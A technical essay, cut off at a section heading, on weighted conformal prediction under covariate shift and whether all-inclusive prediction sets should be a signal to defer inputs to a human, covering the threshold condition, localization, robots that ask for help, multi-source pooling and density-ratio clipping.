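# All-inclusive conformal prediction sets as a signal to defer on inputs outside the calibration data

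## How weighted conformal prediction works and when its sets include everything

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that replace a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantee how often the set will contain the true one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. A hospital that runs a classifier on biopsy images might ask for sets that contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. The sets would then tend to contain one diagnosis for clear images and several for doubtful ones. The method works with any model, although a poor one produces larger sets, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution. It needs labelled examples that the model was not trained on, and future inputs must come from the same distribution as those examples.

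Deployed systems often break that last condition. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction to restore the guarantee in one common version of the problem. The method gives more weight to labelled examples that are typical of deployment. When the labelled examples carry too little weight for a given input, it returns a set of every possible answer, which is certain to include the correct one but is useless as a prediction.

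It is an open question whether an all-inclusive set is a good reason to hand the input to a human. It may be the right signal, a defect that a better procedure would repair, or a poor substitute for checking separately whether the labelled data cover the input at all. The answer depends on when such sets occur, which a short formula specifies.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It comes down to this:

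1. Train a model on part of the labelled data and hold back the rest. The held-back examples (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) form the calibration set, and n is their number.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly the answer y fits the input x under the model. For a numerical prediction the absolute error will do. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model assigns to class y is a common choice.
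3. Compute the score of every calibration example, and take as threshold q the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of them, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 500 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set for a new image contains every class the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

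The set's coverage, the probability that it contains the true answer, is then at least 1 − α. If no two scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it exceeds 1 − α only slightly when n is large. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new example.

The n + 1 in step 3 counts the n calibration examples plus the new one. If they all come from the same distribution, the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so with probability at least 1 − α it is among the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ smallest. The new score is unknown because it depends on the true answer, so the procedure replaces it with a placeholder at +∞ and takes the 1 − α quantile of the n calibration scores plus the placeholder. Tibshirani and colleagues show that this substitution doesn't change whether the new score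 is at or below the threshold, because raising a score that is already above the quantile leaves the quantile unchanged.

Ordinary conformal prediction can also produce all-inclusive sets when the calibration set is very small. The placeholder holds a share 1/(n + 1) of the total mass, and if that share exceeds α, the quantile falls on the placeholder. The threshold is then infinite, so the set includes every answer. At α = 0.1 this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples, which is rare in practice because few people calibrate on so little data.

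### Why a shift in the inputs breaks the guarantee

The calibration examples come from a distribution P, and the examples in deployment come from a distribution Q. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between P and Q, but the distribution of answers given an input is the same. *Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes pathologists at a medical centre who have too few annotated biopsies and must borrow labelled archives from other hospitals. Scanners, staining and patients differ between hospitals, but the assumption is that the same tissue, imaged the same way, would get the same diagnosis anywhere.

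The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with two groups. The model does well on group 1 and badly on group 2, and group 1 is more common in calibration than in deployment. The calibration scores are therefore better overall than the scores in deployment, and the threshold is too low.

Suppose the scores in group 1 always lie below 1, those in group 2 always lie above 1, and the calibration set has 90 examples from group 1 and 10 from group 2. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest score in group 2. If half of the deployment inputs belong to group 2, the sets cover all of group 1 and about one in eleven cases from group 2. Coverage is then about 55%, against a target of 90%. Real shifts can be milder. In Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment on aerofoil noise, coverage fell to 82.2%.

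### The weighted version

The correction uses the density ratio w(x), which states how much more likely the input x is under Q than under P. An input with w(x) = 5 turns up five times as often in deployment as in calibration. Weighted conformal prediction keeps the scores of the split procedure and changes the mass that each one carries in the quantile. Write W for the sum of the calibration weights, w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ). For a new input x, the masses are

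pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (W + w(x)) on the score of calibration example i,

p∞(x) = w(x) / (W + w(x)) on the placeholder at +∞.

The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution, and the prediction set again contains every answer whose score does not exceed it. The threshold can vary between inputs because it depends on w(x). The rest of this section depends on the mass p∞(x), called the test-point share.

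In the two-group example, the density ratio is 5/9 for group 1 and 5 for group 2. The 90 examples from group 1 now have a total weight of 50, as do the 10 from group 2, and the threshold rises to the ninth smallest of the ten scores in group 2. A new case from group 2 falls at or below it about nine times in eleven. Coverage over the whole deployment population returns to about 91%.

A small extension of the ranking argument explains why this works. If all n + 1 examples are shuffled together with no record of which one came from deployment, each has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the deployment example when there is no shift. With a covariate shift, each example's probability is proportional to its density ratio, and the formula uses that probability as the example's mass. The weighted quantile therefore describes where the deployment score is likely to fall.

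On this basis, Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α when the new example comes from Q. The proof requires that the shift is a pure covariate shift, that the density ratio is known up to a constant factor (which cancels in the formula), and that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. This last condition means any region of inputs with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, which keeps the density ratio finite. Users who estimate the ratio from data lose the finite-sample guarantee, and their coverage depends on how good the estimate is.

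Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, points out that the theorem's guarantee is marginal, so it doesn't ensure coverage for a particular input x or for the particular calibration sample a user has. Coverage also has no general upper bound to match the 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) of the unweighted case, because a single example can carry a large part of the mass when examples are weighted. An all-inclusive set always contains the true answer, so it counts as a success in the average that the theorem guarantees.

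### When the threshold is infinite

The calibration scores are all finite, and together they hold the mass 1 − p∞(x). If that mass reaches 1 − α, the quantile is one of the calibration scores. If it falls short, the quantile can only be the placeholder. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, states the condition in this form: the threshold is infinite if and only if the calibration masses sum to less than 1 − α. In other words, the test-point share exceeds α. Multiplying out gives a version that is easier to picture:

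w(x) / (W + w(x)) > α, which is the same as W / w(x) < (1 − α)/α.

W / w(x) is the sum of the calibration weights in units of the new input's weight. A calibration example with the same density ratio as the new input counts as one, and an example with a tenth of that ratio counts as a tenth. The threshold is finite only if this count is at least 9 at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. With equal weights the count is n, so the minimum at α = 0.1 is nine examples, as in the unweighted case.

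The condition does not depend on the scores or the model. With the same calibration inputs and density ratio, an excellent model and a useless one therefore yield all-inclusive sets on the same inputs. The condition can also be checked before the model runs.

Because w averages to 1 under P, W is close to n unless the ratio varies wildly, and the threshold becomes infinite when w(x) exceeds roughly nα/(1 − α). With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, this happens for inputs more than about 111 times as likely in deployment as in calibration. The cutoff grows in proportion to the number of calibration examples. When a few rare inputs carry most of the weight, a typical sample misses them, so W is below n and the true cutoff is lower than this estimate.

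The change from a finite set to an all-inclusive one is abrupt. As the test-point share rises towards α, the threshold increases through the top calibration scores, and at a share of α it equals the largest score with positive weight. Above α, it is infinite. A user who looks only at the sets may see an interval of ordinary width for one input and the whole real line for a slightly less typical one.

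A classifier with three classes can return all three even when the threshold is finite, because the calibration scores are high and the model is unsure. Sets with an infinite threshold have a different cause, and "all-inclusive set" here refers only to them.

The other qualification concerns randomised versions of the method, such as the one Li analyses, which use an extra random draw to bring coverage down to exactly 1 − α. In these versions, an answer whose score is above every calibration score enters the set with probability 1 − α/p∞(x) when the share p∞(x) exceeds α, and never otherwise. At α = 0.1 and a share of 0.2, the same input would get an unlimited set half the time. A decision to defer based on the set would then depend on the random draw, so it is better to monitor the share.

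### A region that the calibration data barely reach

Suppose, for example, that a hospital calibrates its classifier on patients of all ages and then uses it only on patients over ninety. The test distribution Q is then the calibration distribution P restricted to a region that holds a fraction ε of P's mass. The density ratio is 1/ε inside the region and 0 outside.

If K of the n calibration examples fall inside the region, each of them has the same weight as the new input, and the rest have zero weight. So W / w(x) = K, and the test-point share is 1/(K + 1). Weighted conformal prediction then reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction on those K examples. At α = 0.1, the threshold is finite only if K is at least 9. When K = 9, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores.

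K follows a binomial distribution with mean nε. For n = 1,000 the chances of a finite threshold are:

| Fraction of P in the region (ε) | Density ratio in the region | Expected calibration examples there | Chance of a finite threshold at α = 0.1 (K ≥ 9) | Chance at α = 0.05 (K ≥ 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 5 | about 7% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | about 67% | under 1% |
| 2% | 50 | 20 | over 99% | about 62% |

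As the region's share of the calibration distribution rises from half a percent to two percent, the prediction set goes from nearly always all-inclusive to nearly always finite. In the middle row, the region contains ten examples on average, one more than a finite set requires, but a third of all calibration samples still have too few examples there.

In this example every deployment input has the same share, so one draw of the calibration set gives all-inclusive sets to every patient over ninety, while another draw from the same population, with the same model, gives them to none. Whether an input gets an all-inclusive set therefore depends on the calibration sample as well as the input, which the phrase "outside the calibration data" can obscure.

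### No support, thin support and zero weights

The support of a distribution is roughly the region where it has mass. A support mismatch occurs when deployment inputs fall where P has no mass, or so little that the calibration sample contains almost no examples. Both cases can produce the same all-inclusive set, but the theorem applies to them differently.

If a classifier is calibrated only on adults but also deployed on children, the calibration distribution P gives children probability zero and the deployment distribution Q does not. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and the coverage theorem does not apply. The density ratio has a zero in its denominator, which Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) describe in *KMM-CP* as the ratio diverging. A more basic problem, which Ying and colleagues explain for disjoint supports, is that the labelled data contain no evidence about the answers in the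 new region, so no method can quantify the uncertainty there without further assumptions.

One can still extend the procedure by hand, assigning an all-inclusive set to every input outside the support of the calibration distribution. This is a natural choice because the test point's share of the total weight tends to 1 as w(x) grows without limit. It also preserves coverage, since the sets outside the support always contain the true outcome, and the deployment inputs inside it follow a restricted version of Q whose density ratio differs from w only by a constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized. However, the extension requires knowing where the support ends, and an estimated ratio may well be finite beyond that boundary.

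The theorem does cover thin support. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in calibration and a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and the same variance in deployment. Both distributions have the whole real line as support, so absolute continuity holds, and the density ratio is exp(2.5x − 3.125), which is finite everywhere but unbounded. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rule of thumb puts the cutoff at a ratio of about 56, which corresponds to x ≈ 2.86. About 36% of deployment inputs lie beyond that point and would go to a human, even though every assumption of the theorem holds. A calibration set of 500 has about one example there on average. In simulations with a shift of comparable strength and the same number of calibration examples, Pournaderi found that 38% of the prediction sets were infinite.

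Q never produces an input with w(x) = 0. If all the calibration weights are also zero, the share is 0/0, and Pournaderi returns the whole real line by convention. Li returns every answer for any input of zero weight, whatever the calibration weights are, and notes that such inputs don't affect coverage under Q. These all-inclusive sets come from a definition and don't reflect how much evidence the calibration data hold. By contrast, if w(x) is positive and every calibration weight is zero, as when K = 0 in the region example, the formula itself gives a share of 1, so the set is all-inclusive without any convention.

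### The deferral rule

The deferral rule computes the test-point share w(x) / (W + w(x)) for each deployment input. If the share exceeds α, the rule passes the input to a human; otherwise it returns the finite prediction set and lets the system act on it. Besides the usual calibration set, the rule needs only the density ratio, which in practice is estimated using a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs.

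The weights are often accompanied by an effective sample size, which *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains as the number of equally weighted examples that would determine the quantile with the same precision. Kish's formula gives it as the square of the sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is a property of the calibration sample, so it is the same for every new input, whereas the test-point share is calculated separately for each input.

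The rule has no tuning parameter of its own, which is attractive, but this means α sets both the error rate that the user accepts and the point at which a human takes over. With 1,000 calibration examples, a hospital that raises its coverage target from 90% to 95% lowers the density ratio at which it defers from about 111 to about 53. At 99% coverage, it would defer on any input more than about ten times as likely in deployment as in calibration.

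## The case for treating an all-inclusive set as a reason to ask a human

The argument for deferring to a human on all-inclusive sets starts from a limit on what any procedure can learn from the calibration set. The argument is strongest for inputs in regions where the calibration distribution has no mass.

### What the calibration data cannot settle

The hospital in the earlier example calibrates its classifier on adults but also uses it on children. Two hypothetical worlds fit its calibration data equally well. In one, disease looks the same at every age, and the classifier is as accurate on children as on adults. In the other, childhood disease looks different under the microscope, and the classifier is nearly always wrong about it. The adults are identical in both worlds, so any procedure that works from the calibration set returns the same prediction sets for children equally often in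 each. If those sets usually omit some diagnosis, they usually miss the correct answer in a third hypothetical world where that diagnosis is correct.

This limits how small the sets can be. To guarantee 90% coverage for a child in every such world, a procedure has to include each possible diagnosis at least 90% of the time. With ten possible diagnoses, its sets must therefore contain at least nine on average. If the answer is a number with no bounds, their average length must be infinite. Returning every answer is therefore only slightly more cautious than the guarantee requires.

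The covariate-shift assumption doesn't help here, because the calibration data include no children and so provide no distribution of answers to match. Justifying a smaller set requires an extra assumption, such as that disease looks the same at every age. That may well be true, and a pathologist may have good reason to believe it, but it can't be tested with scores from adults. Deferral leaves the judgement to someone who may, but won't necessarily, know about children.

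Taken too far, this reasoning would make the system defer on every input. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Marginal Validity* that no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage at each value of a continuous input without returning essentially uninformative sets, even when calibration and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. So the lack of a guarantee for one particular patient can't be the reason to defer. A 43-year-old differs from a child because the adult belongs to a population that the calibration set samples. Conformal prediction can control the average error rate over that population, but it can't use adult data to do the same for children.

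### Carrying the guarantee past the support

The coverage theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues stops at the edge of the calibration distribution's support, but a designer who knows where that edge lies can keep total coverage on target by returning all-inclusive sets beyond it. Setting the argument out in full shows what it requires. Let S be a region of inputs inside the support, and let π be the share of deployment inputs that fall in S. There are five steps:

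1. Write the deployment distribution as a mixture, Q = π Q_in + (1 − π) Q_out, where Q_in is Q restricted to S and Q_out is the rest.
2. Inside S, the density ratio of Q_in to P is w(x)/π, which is finite, and the constant 1/π cancels. Any calibration examples outside S get weight zero.
3. A new input that falls in S is a draw from Q_in, and the calibration set is still a sample from P. The theorem applies, so weighted conformal prediction covers the true answer with probability at least 1 − α.
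4. For a new input outside S, return every answer. Coverage there is 1.
5. Total coverage is at least π(1 − α) + (1 − π) = 1 − πα, which is never below 1 − α.

If a fifth of the hospital's patients are children, π is 0.8, and total coverage at α = 0.1 is at least 92%.

The argument still needs a pure covariate shift and a density ratio known up to a constant, but only inside S. Outside S, the full set contains the correct diagnosis no matter how different the disease looks in children, as long as that diagnosis is on the classifier's list.

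The designer must also be able to tell whether a new input lies in S, and must fix S without looking at the calibration sample. Checking whether an input lies in S is easy when the boundary is an age recorded in the patient's file, but may be very hard when it depends on a scanner artefact or an unusual tissue type. The designer doesn't have to find the whole support, because any region known to lie inside it will do. Making S too small only sends more cases to humans, while making it too large can break the guarantee. Suppose 5% of all patients are children whose files lack an age, and the system treats them as adults. The theorem doesn't guarantee coverage for these children, so the lower bound on total coverage falls from 92% to 87%.

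These bounds count every deferred case as a success, so they don't show how often the system is wrong on the inputs it answers.

### A cut-off that follows from the error rate

A separate novelty detector scores how unusual each input is, and someone has to choose the score at which a human takes over. The rule of deferring when the prediction set includes every label instead gets its cut-off from α and the weights.

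Suppose that eight calibration examples have the same weight as the new input and the rest have none. The most cautious threshold available from these examples is their largest score. Without ties, the new score exceeds it with probability 1/9, or 11.1%, which is more than the 10% the user tolerates. A ninth such example would lower the probability to exactly 10%. The threshold therefore becomes infinite when even the largest observed score is too low to meet the target. A designer could double the largest score for safety, but whether that is enough depends on how often very large scores occur, and eight examples are too few to establish that.

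This gives the cut-off a meaning that an arbitrary novelty score lacks. It also lets the hospital set up the rule, which has no tuning parameter, without collecting examples of novel inputs. The rule still fails to flag some novel inputs.

### Localized conformal prediction

A related method, localized conformal prediction, returns infinite thresholds for a similar reason, and Guan, who introduced it in *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019), has defended them. The method weights calibration examples by how close they are to the new input. It was originally designed to adapt the width of prediction intervals to regions where the model is more or less accurate, with no shift between calibration and deployment.

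The weights come from a function called a localizer. A simple one is exp(−|x − x′|/h), which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. Each calibration score gets mass in proportion to the localizer's value between its input and the new one, and the placeholder at infinity gets mass in proportion to 1. Because the weights change with the new input, the usual ranking argument fails, and coverage can fall far below the target. Guan restores the guarantee by adjusting the quantile level.

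Before that adjustment, *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) gives an infinite threshold when the closeness weights of the calibration examples sum to less than (1 − α)/α, which is the condition from weighted conformal prediction. At α = 0.1, an input needs the equivalent of at least nine calibration examples at its exact location to get a finite threshold.

The 2019 paper also combines localization with density ratios and tests the combination on a strong covariate shift. The 500 calibration inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the deployment inputs follow one with the same variance but mean 3. About 84% of deployment inputs lie above 2, where a typical calibration sample has 11 or 12 examples. In that region, the localized version can produce wider intervals than weighted conformal prediction, and more infinite ones. Guan writes that the wider and infinite intervals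 "might actually be desirable", because a user could want an infinite interval "to characterize the lack in training samples".

Guan's 2021 judgement is more guarded. Guan describes a procedure with a small bandwidth as "more alert", because it gives infinite intervals to inputs that the calibration data underrepresent, but says that whether this is bad is "subjective". In four simulations with 1,000 calibration examples and a 95% coverage target, the smallest bandwidth made between 14% and 29% of the intervals infinite. For inputs that received finite intervals at every bandwidth, the average interval at the smallest bandwidth was no longer than at the largest, and in one simulation it was less than half as long.

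Guan's experiments on real data give stronger evidence that infinite intervals pick out troublesome inputs. On two data sets about the number of comments on Facebook posts, one ordinary conformal method, which scales its errors by an estimate of their spread, produced intervals with an average length above 100. After Guan removed every input for which any localized procedure had returned an infinite interval, the average fell below 1 on both data sets. Each localized procedure returned infinite intervals for at most 3% of inputs, so a small group of inputs accounted for almost all of the excess length. This supports the deferral view only indirectly, because the calibration and test data came from the same distribution and Guan compared the lengths of the intervals, not their errors.

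Localization also brings back the choice that the deferral rule avoids, because a user can get more or fewer infinite intervals by changing the bandwidth. Guan's tuning procedure caps their average share, and with the bandwidths it selected, at most 1% of intervals in the four simulations were infinite. In weighted conformal prediction, the deployment distribution fixes the weights, so a designer who wants fewer deferrals has to collect more calibration data or tolerate a higher error rate.

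*Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) randomises localization, which brings it even closer to weighted conformal prediction. The procedure draws a random centre near the new input and weights all inputs, including the new one, by their closeness to that centre. Given the centre, the new input behaves like a draw from a shifted distribution whose density ratio is the closeness weight, so the weighted theorem applies directly and the quantile level needs no adjustment.

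Conrad and colleagues analyse this version and explain its infinite thresholds. If the new input dominates the weights, the method "returns a conservative set rather than relying on insufficient local calibration mass", which they present as the usual finite-sample correction. In addition to the coverage guarantee, they bound how far a set's length and coverage at a given input can differ from the ideal. This bound assumes that the density of inputs never falls below some positive minimum, and it grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. Where support is very thin, the full set remains valid, but the bound becomes too loose to be informative.

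### Robots that ask when more than one option remains

Neither Guan nor Conrad and colleagues discuss what a user should do with an infinite interval, but robotics offers a precedent. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present KnowNo, a system they built in which a language model plans a robot's actions and conformal prediction determines when the robot asks a person.

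The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. Without the fifth option, even a set containing every option could omit the right step. The model assigns a probability to each option. Ren and colleagues computed a threshold from about 400 labelled scenarios and tightened it so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If not, the robot shows the options in the set to a person, who picks one or halts the operation. As long as the person answers correctly, the plan fails only when the set omits the right option, so 85% coverage gives a plan success rate of at least 85%.

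In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62%. In a sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, plan success rose from 41% to 76%, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced the original language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, plan success in the kitchen task stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of cases. The weaker model required more human time but did not lower the success rate, which is how a deferral signal ought to work.

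All of this assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. KnowNo applies one threshold to every scenario, so an overconfident language model in an unfamiliar kitchen can produce a set with a single option, and the robot will act on it. Density ratios would address this case without changing the rule for asking. A scenario with too little comparable calibration data would get all five options, and the robot already asks for help whenever the set has more than one.

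Later systems have kept the rule and tested it under shift, mostly without correcting for the shift. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still describes KnowNo's guarantee as marginal and dependent on exchangeable data. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings and ask for help when the set of possible moves exceeds a size that the operator chooses. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes with the correct move in the set at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings absent from calibration, this share fell below the target. *ENCP* mentions weighted conformal prediction as a possible correction when density ratios are available but does not apply it.

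Density ratios are often unavailable in this setting. *CoFineLLM* (2025), on robot planning, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), on translating instructions into formal logic, both test on scenarios from a distribution that the designer cannot sample in advance. Estimating a density ratio would require such samples. Coverage stayed at the 95% target in the CoFineLLM experiments, although no theorem guarantees this, and ConformalNL2LTL states that its guarantee does not hold under the shift. *INSIGHT* (2025), which compares ways for a robot to decide when to request help, claims formal coverage for its conformal baselines only within the original distribution. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) updates the robot's uncertainty as a human expert corrects the robot, so that it asks more often when the expert's behaviour changes. This method requires a supply of correct answers during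 deployment.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a filter for harmful text that comes closest to the deferral rule. When an alarm detects a shift, the system estimates density ratios, recomputes the threshold with weighted scores, and abstains if the prediction set is empty or contains more than one class. Because the only classes are harmful and harmless, a set with more than one class contains every answer. An infinite threshold produces such a set, but a finite one can too when the classifier is unsure. The paper says that reweighting would restore coverage if the ratios were accurate and the weighting included the new input's own ratio. The infinite threshold depends on the second condition. The paper's experiment can't show whether the abstention trigger works under covariate shift, because every calibration example was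 harmless and every example after the shift was harmful.

None of these papers proposes asking a human for help when weighted conformal prediction gives an infinite threshold. The robots ask because the model's output leaves more than one option plausible. Guan's infinite intervals indicate a shortage of data, but Guan does not assign anyone to deal with it.

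## The case for treating all-inclusive sets as a defect to repair

When calibration data are scarce, a statistician can look for more data or a better procedure instead of deferring to a human. From that point of view, an all-inclusive set is a failure of the method. Coverage alone is a weak standard, because a procedure could reach exactly 90% coverage by ignoring the input and returning every diagnosis for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest. *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of weighted conformal prediction. It proposes judging the method by how often its intervals are finite and how often the finite ones contain the true value. In the paper's simulation, coverage among the finite intervals can fall below the target while total coverage stays above it.

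The proposed repairs all make infinite thresholds rarer, but for different reasons, and some leave no signal for a deferral rule to use.

### Combining several labelled sources

Ying and colleagues consider a user with several labelled sources, none of which closely resembles the deployment population. They assume that each source differs from the deployment population only by covariate shift, and that all of them have the same support.

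Two simple ways of combining the sources fail. If the user computes a set from each source and keeps the shortest, the coverage guarantee no longer holds, because this favours sets that are too short by chance. A majority vote fails when only one of several sources has enough data for the input, because the other sources all return all-inclusive sets and the combined set is then all-inclusive too.

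Their first method, selective Bonferroni, works as follows:

1. Guess how many sources are needed to cover the deployment population. Call this number K.
2. Take a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. For each input and each source, use unlabelled data from the source to check whether the test-point share is at most α/K.
3. Choose the source that passes this check for the most inputs, set those inputs aside, and repeat with the rest until K sources are chosen or no inputs remain.
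4. If this selects m sources, compute a weighted conformal set from each at the level 1 − α/m, and return the answers that appear in all m sets.

Each set misses the true answer with probability at most α/m, so the probability that at least one of them misses it is at most α. The guarantee still holds after the selection because the selection doesn't use the calibration examples. The final set is finite if at least one source gives a finite set, but each source now has to meet a stricter level. At α = 0.1, a finite set usually requires at least nine equivalent calibration examples. When the user selects two sources, at least one of them needs 19, and when the user selects three, at least one needs 29.

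The second method, data pooling, merges the sources and treats them as one sample from a mixture. It then runs weighted conformal prediction once, using the density ratio of the deployment population to that mixture. Suppose two hospital archives each contain 12 patients over ninety, and the classifier will serve only such patients. Selective Bonferroni with both archives returns every diagnosis, because neither archive has the 19 relevant examples it needs. Pooling the archives gives 24 relevant examples, which is enough to return a finite set.

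This benefit of pooling comes with a weaker guarantee. Taking a fixed number of examples from each hospital is not quite the same as drawing independently from the mixture, so the lower bound on coverage drops by the total variation distance between the two sampling schemes. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is usually hard to bound, so users have to assume it is small.

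Ying and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with ten input variables, two to ten sources and a 90% coverage target. They estimated the density ratios with random forests. The input variables were independent of each other in the deployment data. Within each source, they were weakly correlated in one setting and strongly correlated in the other, and the strong correlation leaves much less overlap with the deployment data.

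| Method | Finite intervals, weak correlation | Finite intervals, strong correlation | Average length of finite intervals, strong correlation | Total coverage, weak correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Bonferroni, one source | 97.8% | 53.6% | 0.446 | 90.5% |
| Selective Bonferroni, up to three sources | 98.6% | 44.4% | 0.515 | 94.8% |
| Data pooling | 99.8% | 92.1% | 0.400 | 90.0% |
| Shortest interval from any source | 99.8% | 83.2% | 0.417 | 84.9% |

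This is good evidence for the repair view. With strong correlation, the best single source left 46% of intervals infinite and pooling left 8%, so most of the infinite intervals came from the choice of source rather than a lack of relevant labels. Bonferroni did worse with more sources here because the stricter level outweighed what the extra sources added. In a one-dimensional simulation with narrow sources and known density ratios, however, the extra sources raised the proportion of finite intervals from 58% to 75%. With 50 strongly correlated variables, pooling still gave finite intervals 91% of the time, compared with 24% for Bonferroni with up to three sources.

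Pooling also makes the deferral signal more meaningful. When the system uses one hospital's archive, it may produce an all-inclusive set only because the patients similar to the test case are in another hospital's archive. If the set is still all-inclusive after pooling, the archives together hold too few similar patients. However, if one hospital uses different diagnostic criteria, the covariate-shift assumption fails. Its examples then lower the test-point share without providing valid evidence, and the system answers cases that it should have deferred.

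### Clipping the density ratios

Even when no set is all-inclusive, a single calibration example with a huge weight can control the threshold. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) addresses this problem and constructs an example in which a small region is common in deployment but very rare in calibration. If the region holds 0.01% of the calibration distribution and 10% of the deployment distribution, the density ratio is about 1,000 inside it and 0.9 outside.

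With 100 calibration examples, there is a 1% chance that one lands in the region. That example then holds about 92% of the mass, so at α = 0.1 the threshold for an ordinary input can be no higher than that example's score. In Wang and Goel's construction, scores inside the region are lower than scores anywhere else, so the prediction set for every ordinary input misses the correct answer. Deferral doesn't prevent these errors, because the test-point share of an ordinary input is below 0.1% and the system answers it.

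Their remedy is to cap the density ratio at a maximum B. Tibshirani and colleagues had capped ratios after estimating them, to avoid numerical trouble. Wang and Goel build the cap into the estimation, in a method that they call clipped least-squares importance fitting. The unclipped version, least-squares importance fitting, chooses from a class of candidate functions v the one that minimises

½ · (average of v(x)² over calibration inputs) − (average of v(x) over deployment inputs).

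Apart from a constant, this estimates half the mean squared error between v and the true ratio w. It doesn't require knowing w, because the average of v · w under P equals the average of v under Q. The clipped version replaces every candidate v with min(v, B) before minimising. With unlimited data and a class that contains w, the result is min(w, B). The number of examples needed depends on B and the complexity of the class, not on how extreme w becomes. However, the clipped problem is generally non-convex, which can make it hard to solve even when the original is easy.

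Clipping removes some of the weight that the deployment distribution should have. Wang and Goel measure the loss by the clipping bias:

Δ_B = E_P[(w(X) − B)₊] = 1 − E_P[min(w(X), B)],

where (w − B)₊ is the excess of w over B, or zero if there is none. The two forms are equal because w averages to 1 under P. The second is easy to estimate: average the learned clipped ratio over a fresh sample of calibration inputs and subtract the result from 1. If calibration inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and w(x) = 1/(2√x), the bias is 1/(4B), which is 5% at B = 5 and 2.5% at B = 10.

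The bias also determines the size of the correction. Wang and Goel show that clipping and estimation together lower average coverage by at most Δ_B plus an estimation error ε. They therefore raise the coverage target from 1 − α to 1 − α plus the estimated bias plus 3ε, which restores average coverage of at least 1 − α if the candidate class contains the true ratio. With a slightly larger correction and enough calibration data, the guarantee holds for nearly every individual calibration set. Coverage then also stays below about 1 − α + 2Δ_B + 12ε, so when the bias is small, the method can't meet its target by always returning the all-inclusive set.

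Wang and Goel tested clipping with a coverage target of 80%. On simulated Gaussian data with 100 input variables and 600 examples, coverage varied much less between trials with clipping than with ordinary weighted conformal prediction. Very low caps reduced average coverage slightly. On iWildCam, a collection of about 203,000 wildlife photographs of 182 species, they calibrated on 20 camera locations and tested on 20 others, in 30 trials. Unweighted conformal prediction fell well short of the target on average. Both weighted methods came close to it, and coverage varied less between trials with clipping. Caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage.

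A third data set, on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, gave a less favourable result. When the shift was in the proportion of Black residents, coverage fell far below the target with low clipping caps, but not with high caps or unclipped weighting. Wang and Goel suggest that their candidate class may have failed to capture this shift. If so, the correction can't help, because it relies on the same estimated ratio.

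The per-input signal disappears. Wang and Goel's threshold omits the placeholder at infinity, so it is the same for every input. In versions that keep the placeholder, a low enough cap prevents the test-point share from ever reaching α. Only the estimated bias remains, and it measures how much of the deployment population has poor support in the calibration data. If a region holds 10% of the deployment population and 0.1% of the calibration data, the ratio is 100, and a cap of 20 leaves a bias of 10% − 20 × 0.1% = 8%. The hospital would learn that its calibration set badly underrepresents some of its patients, but not which ones.

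The second form of the bias also accounts for inputs outside the support, which Wang and Goel's theorems exclude. If a fifth of patients are children and the calibration set has none, the true ratio averages 0.8 over the calibration distribution, so the bias is at least 20%. At α = 0.1 the corrected target would exceed 100%, so the threshold would have to be infinite and every patient, adult or child, would get an all-inclusive set. A hospital would do better to check the bias before deployment and treat a value near α as a reason to collect more labels.

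### Weighting whole groups

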